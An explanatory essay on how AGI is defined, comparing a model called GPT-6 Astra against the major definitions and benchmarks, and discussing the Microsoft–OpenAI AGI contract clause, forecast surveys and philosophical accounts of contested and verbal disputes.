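A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society concluded that none is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities they cover. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

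The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Most office workers could do many of the computer tasks but none of the mathematics. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how difficult the designers made the test, but they fit the jagged profile of earlier models.

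Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. A different and more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra formalised it, putting it into a form that a computer can check, and verified it. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several have done, because a company could otherwise claim to have AGI by combining the best results of models that nobody can use together.

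Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks. He wrote it with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, for a bet they made on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agree that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

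They think ordinary adults could be expected to do four of the tasks:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- understand a new novel well enough to answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it

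Two of the tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The remaining four are at the limits of human ability. The AI would have to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

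The rules also address what counts as one system. They exclude ten completely separate programs but allow some adaptation to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide. The list contains no physical tasks, partly because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

Only six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or professionals, so a system must complete at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. Hardly any human could do that. Forrester fairly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Although passing would be very good evidence of AGI, failing would be poor evidence against it. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But few well-educated adults could write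 an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and Marcus and Brundage wrote the list about ten months before that definition came out.

In September Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Formalising proofs may be the first at which one succeeds. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic's newest models have formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on a broader test, which requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video-game task, but small turn-based puzzles cover a much narrower range than the "almost any" new game that the task requires.

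### Astra against each definition

The table compares Astra with the main definitions. "Not tested" means nobody has run a test that would settle the matter, even if there is some relevant evidence.

| Definition | Evidence it calls for | What GPT-6 Astra showed | Models of November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Attempts an open-ended range of tasks | Does so, like earlier LLMs | Same | Met |
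| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most paid work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2: 41.3% | Not met |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of tasks | No broad comparison with skilled adults | No broad comparison | Not tested |
| Legg and Hutter | Earns rewards across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score | Same | Not tested |
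| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% standard harness, 99.9% provider's | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% and 100%; Fable 5.2: 79% standard | Not met |
| Wang | Keeps adapting with limited knowledge and resources | No direct test | No direct test | Not tested |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Adapts as generally as a human scientist | Helped improve a result about prime numbers | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open physics problems | Not tested |
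| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | No published score (GPT-5: 57%) | No published score | Not tested |
| Burnell and colleagues | Profile on ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Good tests of several faculties are lacking | Same | Not tested |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Adapts to exceed people at any task they can do | No agreed test | No agreed test | Not tested |
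| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, decided by judges | No ruling | No ruling, but progress on formalising proofs | Not tested |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Learns, collaborates and builds tools under close supervision | Passes, in Forrester's judgement | Not assessed | Met |

Fried reported the prime-number result at the launch.

The verdict under OpenAI's charter is fairly secure. The Remote Labor Index covers only remote projects, but adding physical work would hardly raise the score of a system without a body. Astra did better on Epoch AI's own office tasks, averaging 65%, but a system can earn partial credit on a task without outperforming the person who normally does it.

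Under ARC Prize's definition, the verdict on Astra depends on the harness. ARC Prize expects an AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, and neither Astra nor its successor has matched the human baseline with it. If we accept the provider's harness, the games no longer count against Astra, but the verdict changes only to "not tested", because the definition covers any skill that people can learn.

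The newer models improved on several of Astra's scores, but no verdict changed. Most entries are "not tested", so a confident announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived usually relies on a definition that is easy to meet, or on one so strict that a single failure rules AGI out.

### What a score does settle

A benchmark can refute a claim that machines can't do something if the claim is specific enough. Astra's results, for example, refuted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need more actions than people to finish a game. The claim that machines will never "really understand" a game can't be tested this way unless the person making it says which score would change their mind.

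A low score is weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98% with the provider's. If ARC Prize had published only the lower figure, many people would have concluded that Astra couldn't learn unfamiliar games.

Benchmarks can also rank systems on a stated ability if the conditions are the same and the difference is larger than chance would produce. In November, for example, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. A company that needs a system to explore unfamiliar software with little help has some reason to try Fable first, though it should still test both on that software.

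Benchmark scores can't settle which definition of AGI to use. Brockman and ARC Prize agreed about how well Astra had played, yet only Brockman thought that OpenAI had reached AGI. Better tests wouldn't necessarily resolve such disagreements. Suppose a future system completed every project on the Remote Labor Index but couldn't remember a new fact for two days without notes. An employer might call it AGI and Hendrycks and colleagues would not, even if they agreed on every score.

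## Why researchers, companies and the public mean different things

The employer would give a different answer from Hendrycks and colleagues, and neither would be mistaken, because they want a definition for different reasons. The employer has to decide whether to hire a person or pay for software, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to know how a machine's abilities compare with a person's.

### One word for several jobs

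*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper, distinguishes four purposes that a definition of AGI might serve. People who only want to coordinate need a shared vocabulary, which can be vague. Forecasters need a definition tied to trends they can measure. People guarding against danger need a definition that gives early warning, even if it sometimes causes false alarms. A judge or regulator who has to rule on whether AGI has arrived needs a definition that leads independent people to the same verdict and that interested parties can't manipulate.

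It is hard for one definition of AGI to satisfy researchers, companies and the public at once, because which mistakes are acceptable depends on what the definition is used for. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is still useful, since missing a fire is much worse than a few minutes of noise, but it would be terrible for a court to convict people on the same principle.

For safety, a definition that warns of danger is more useful. Todd pays particular attention to AI that can do AI research, because it might speed up its own improvement. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate this research before 2029, and thinks that could happen before AI can do most other jobs. Such a system might be very bad at bookkeeping and fall well short of OpenAI's definition while already posing a serious danger.

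Todd also has a practical reason for not calling today's systems AGI. He wants to warn people that AGI will be a big deal, but if they hear that it is already here and see life going on much as before, they may conclude that it was never a big deal.

A scientist may not need a threshold for AGI. Physicists can study temperature without deciding what counts as hot, and Chollet can measure how efficiently a system learns without deciding when it counts as AGI. A forecaster does need a threshold, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the forecast came true. A lawyer needs one too, because crossing it may trigger a payment.

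### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling technology developed before AGI. A clause in the deal let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access if the board determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy.

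OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". The agreement wasn't public, but The Information described it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given investors. OpenAI would pass the test once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

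Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but defining AGI by profit could classify systems oddly. A program that only discovered profitable drugs might qualify, while a system that could do any job might not if several competitors sold equally good systems and drove the price down.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems had to *generate* the money and that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so AGI was probably many years away under that definition. In its later article, The Decoder reported that the systems only had to be *capable* of generating the money, in the judgement of OpenAI's board, although Microsoft had to approve the method. OpenAI could then have declared AGI while it was still losing money.

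By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in what counted as AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10% a year, a rate at which it would double about every seven years. Each man favoured a standard that suited his company, though he may also have believed in it.

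In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could make that decision before. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts that share at about 20%. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

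An expert panel makes it harder for one side to decide in its own favour, but the standard stays vague. Scientific American asked how the experts would know when a machine had reached human-level intelligence. Experts who disagree about AGI in public would presumably have disagreed on the panel too.

Reuters compares the problem to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a return for taking on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague early agreements led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Later bonds relied on measurements anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Insurers care about damage rather than wind, but they accepted a cruder measure because it was harder to argue about.

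Microsoft and OpenAI eventually tied their agreement to fixed dates, which are even harder to argue about. In February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reasonably interprets it as the end of the clause, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything.

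Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to a report cited by Reuters.

### How wording changes the answer

When Fortune reported on the expert panel, it described OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's charter doesn't say "cognitive", so it also covers jobs like nursing and plumbing, and it requires AI to outperform humans, not just match them. Most readers wouldn't notice these differences, but a system could meet Fortune's version years before it met the charter's.

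*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) provides the best evidence of how much wording matters. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

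The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation better by 2116. The gap is strange, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates on them and reassures them. If machines could do every task better, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before they could do every occupation better.

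Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. People may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines despite being told not to.

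The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some people gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of this happening within fixed periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

Some forecasts are wrong even when their wording is clear. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. Everyone knew what solving such a problem meant, so the researchers had misjudged how fast AI would improve.

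A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in April and May of that year. Its definition of AGI is strict. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much as a human.

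Nobody can easily check all of that, so the institute asked people to forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. This makes AGI an event that can be dated, but forecasters had to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. A footnote also describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95% of lawyers but not the best ones could meet the first description but not the footnote's.

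The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would come by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date isn't comparable with the 2047 of Grace and colleagues, because it assumes that agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

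Forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. Half expected it by 2030. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about "weakly general" and "general" AI separately, and its median dates for the two were about three years apart before Astra's release.

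| Who answered | What they forecast | Median date or even odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Epoch AI's forecasters | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
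| Superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, before Astra | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, before Astra | First "general" AI | November 2030 |

Newspapers could report any of these dates as the one when experts expect AGI. The two groups who answered the same question about tasks differ by 17 years, which may be partly because they answered at different times. The gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations is four times as large, even though Grace and colleagues asked researchers both questions in the same survey.

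### Standards that move

Even someone who starts with a clear standard may not stick to it. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter observed that people change what counts as "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the standard. Once a program can do something that seemed uniquely human, people call that ability merely mechanical, and so preserve what is special about humans. A friend of the article's author thinks that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike or superhuman.

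People sometimes change a standard because they have learned something. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue played well without it, which showed that chess was a poor test of broad intelligence. Similarly, Jones and Bergen had good reason to conclude that Turing's game tests humanlikeness more than intelligence, because they had seen how the interrogators made their choices.

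It is harder to defend someone who promises to accept a test, sees a machine pass it, and then asks for another without explaining what was wrong with the first. We can recognize such cases only if people commit to a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their bet.

Companies can have the opposite incentive, because saying they have reached AGI attracts customers, staff and investors. Under the original Microsoft clause, OpenAI could also have regained control of its technology by doing so. Musser notes that researchers used to respond to each advance by moving the boundary between humans and machines to keep the two apart, while the leading AI companies have been trying to remove it.

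But companies don't always lower the bar. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", though it hadn't changed the world much. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, he said in August 2026, when OpenAI's models were much better, that the company hadn't quite reached AGI. He expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. About a week later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

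Huxiu concludes that so much disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because crossing a real threshold would end the argument. The blog post that compared AGI to a holiday in New York took disagreement as a sign that AGI was very close. Both draw conclusions about machines from the way people argue, but if three executives mean different things by "AGI", they will go on disagreeing whatever their machines can do.

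### What the public and the government mean

People outside the field may mean something else by "AGI". Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who use the term mean superintelligence, while others are asking, "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" The definitions based on work, learning and mental abilities don't require consciousness, and Gubrud explicitly left it out. Someone who thinks AGI means a conscious machine would therefore take Brockman's announcement as a much more startling claim than the one he made.

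Surveys that ask lay people what "AGI" means are hard to find. Todd says only about 10% of the public know what the letters stand for, but he doesn't give a source. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought about "AI", a much more familiar term. Chatbots were the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

Other surveys define AGI for respondents and then ask their opinions of it. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compared American adults' views in 2021 and 2023. People increasingly agreed that it was possible to build an AGI, and agreed more weakly that anyone should. Most opposed giving an AGI the same rights as a human being, and opposition was stronger in 2023. It would be odd to ask about rights for a tool, however capable, so that question may have encouraged people to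 picture something with a mind.

Public opinion about AI is hard to interpret. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) warns that people who tell a survey they are worried about AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence. The systems that companies and governments use for decisions are often much simpler statistical models. A law that regulated those models well might do little to reassure people who were worried about autonomous general intelligence.

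The US government has made the vocabulary more confusing. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, so the new official term covers even spam filters. An official who reads a researcher's warning about superintelligence could easily think it refers to ordinary software.

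### Essentially contested concepts

Some of this confusion would disappear if everyone stated a definition. But people also argue about AGI when they know what their opponents mean. The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation for such disputes in 1956. He thought that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested", meaning that competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply them, without being confused, because people use the words both to describe something and to praise it.

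Two people might agree on every fact about how a country runs its elections and courts but disagree about whether it is democratic, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities. Neither will readily give up the word, since calling a country democratic is a compliment.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that "AGI" meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. The term expresses approval, it combines several different qualities, and new cases can change how people use it. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another condition, that people who use the term differently recognise a shared example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun wouldn't accept it as an example of general intelligence.

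The paper predicts that better evidence about what AI can do won't by itself end the dispute. This seems right while AI's abilities are so uneven that a system can satisfy one definition and fail another, but it may not stay right. If a system did every job better than people, learned faster than they do and had no weak mental abilities, there would be much less to argue about, just as people argue about whether a 17-year-old is an adult but not about whether a 40-year-old is. Some people might still want to know whether the system was conscious.

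In the meantime, the paper suggests judging definitions by how well they would work as public standards. Its five criteria are whether competent people could agree on a test, whether the definition requires breadth, what it requires about autonomy, whom it compares the machine to, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets a middling score on all five. Its autonomy score is puzzling, because the paper says the definition doesn't state a position on autonomy, yet the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". One person chose and scored all the definitions, and others might score them differently.

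The more useful part is a set of questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who gives it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. In the Microsoft agreement, OpenAI wrote the basic definition, both companies stood to gain or lose billions, and OpenAI's board gave the verdict until the panel took over. The two companies could change the rule between themselves, and eventually did. None of this made the definition wrong, as the paper acknowledges, but it was a good reason not to treat a verdict under the contract as a scientific finding.

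### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out whether a disagreement is only about a word. The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, and if they can, they have found out what they disagree about.

Chalmers uses an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk. The squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man is first to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but he is never behind it. People who agree on all this but argue about whether he "goes round" the squirrel disagree only about what the phrase means.

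Agüera y Arcas and Todd disagree over whether AGI has arrived, but their dispute is mostly about the word. Agüera y Arcas says that language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and Todd agrees that they are impressively general. Todd adds that they are still worse than almost all humans at some things, which Agüera y Arcas doesn't need to deny. Whether calling these systems AGI would mislead the public is still a real question, but it is about how people would understand the term rather than what the systems can do.

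The test gives a more mixed result for an exchange about GPT-6 Astra, where it would require Brockman, Goertzel and Bach to avoid the words "AGI", "general" and "intelligence". Brockman thought that OpenAI had reached AGI. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Bach complained that today's models need far too much text and computing power.

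Goertzel's first remark was that Astra did nothing beyond what he can do. Brockman could accept this without changing his position, because an AI that did everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would meet many definitions of AGI. But the remark doesn't establish that Astra can do everything Goertzel can. It would also be true of a pocket calculator, which does nothing he couldn't do with enough time and paper. To find out whether the two disagree, someone would have to ask Goertzel which parts of his work Astra can't do.

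If by "creative spark" Goertzel means that Astra won't come up with ideas that experts find original, he and Brockman may disagree about a fact. Researchers could test this by asking experts to judge proposals from Astra and from people without knowing which were which. If he means something about how Astra produces its ideas, which might not affect the ideas themselves, a test like that can't settle the disagreement. It would then depend on Block's question of whether behaviour is enough.

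Bach and Brockman seem to agree on the facts. Nobody denies that OpenAI trained Astra on an enormous amount of data, but the two differ over whether this matters, which depends on what each wants from AI. Bach could turn this into a factual dispute by predicting, for instance, that such a model will always do badly in fields with little data, and Brockman might well disagree.

Brockman's own standard is that a system should learn from its user and adapt. Applying it also requires testing whether written notes are enough for a system to keep improving at a job.

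The word "can" may cause the same trouble. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it has to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. An enthusiast who says Astra can do a day's work and a sceptic who says it can't may therefore disagree only about how often a worker is allowed to fail, and they would have to ban the word "can" as well to find that out.
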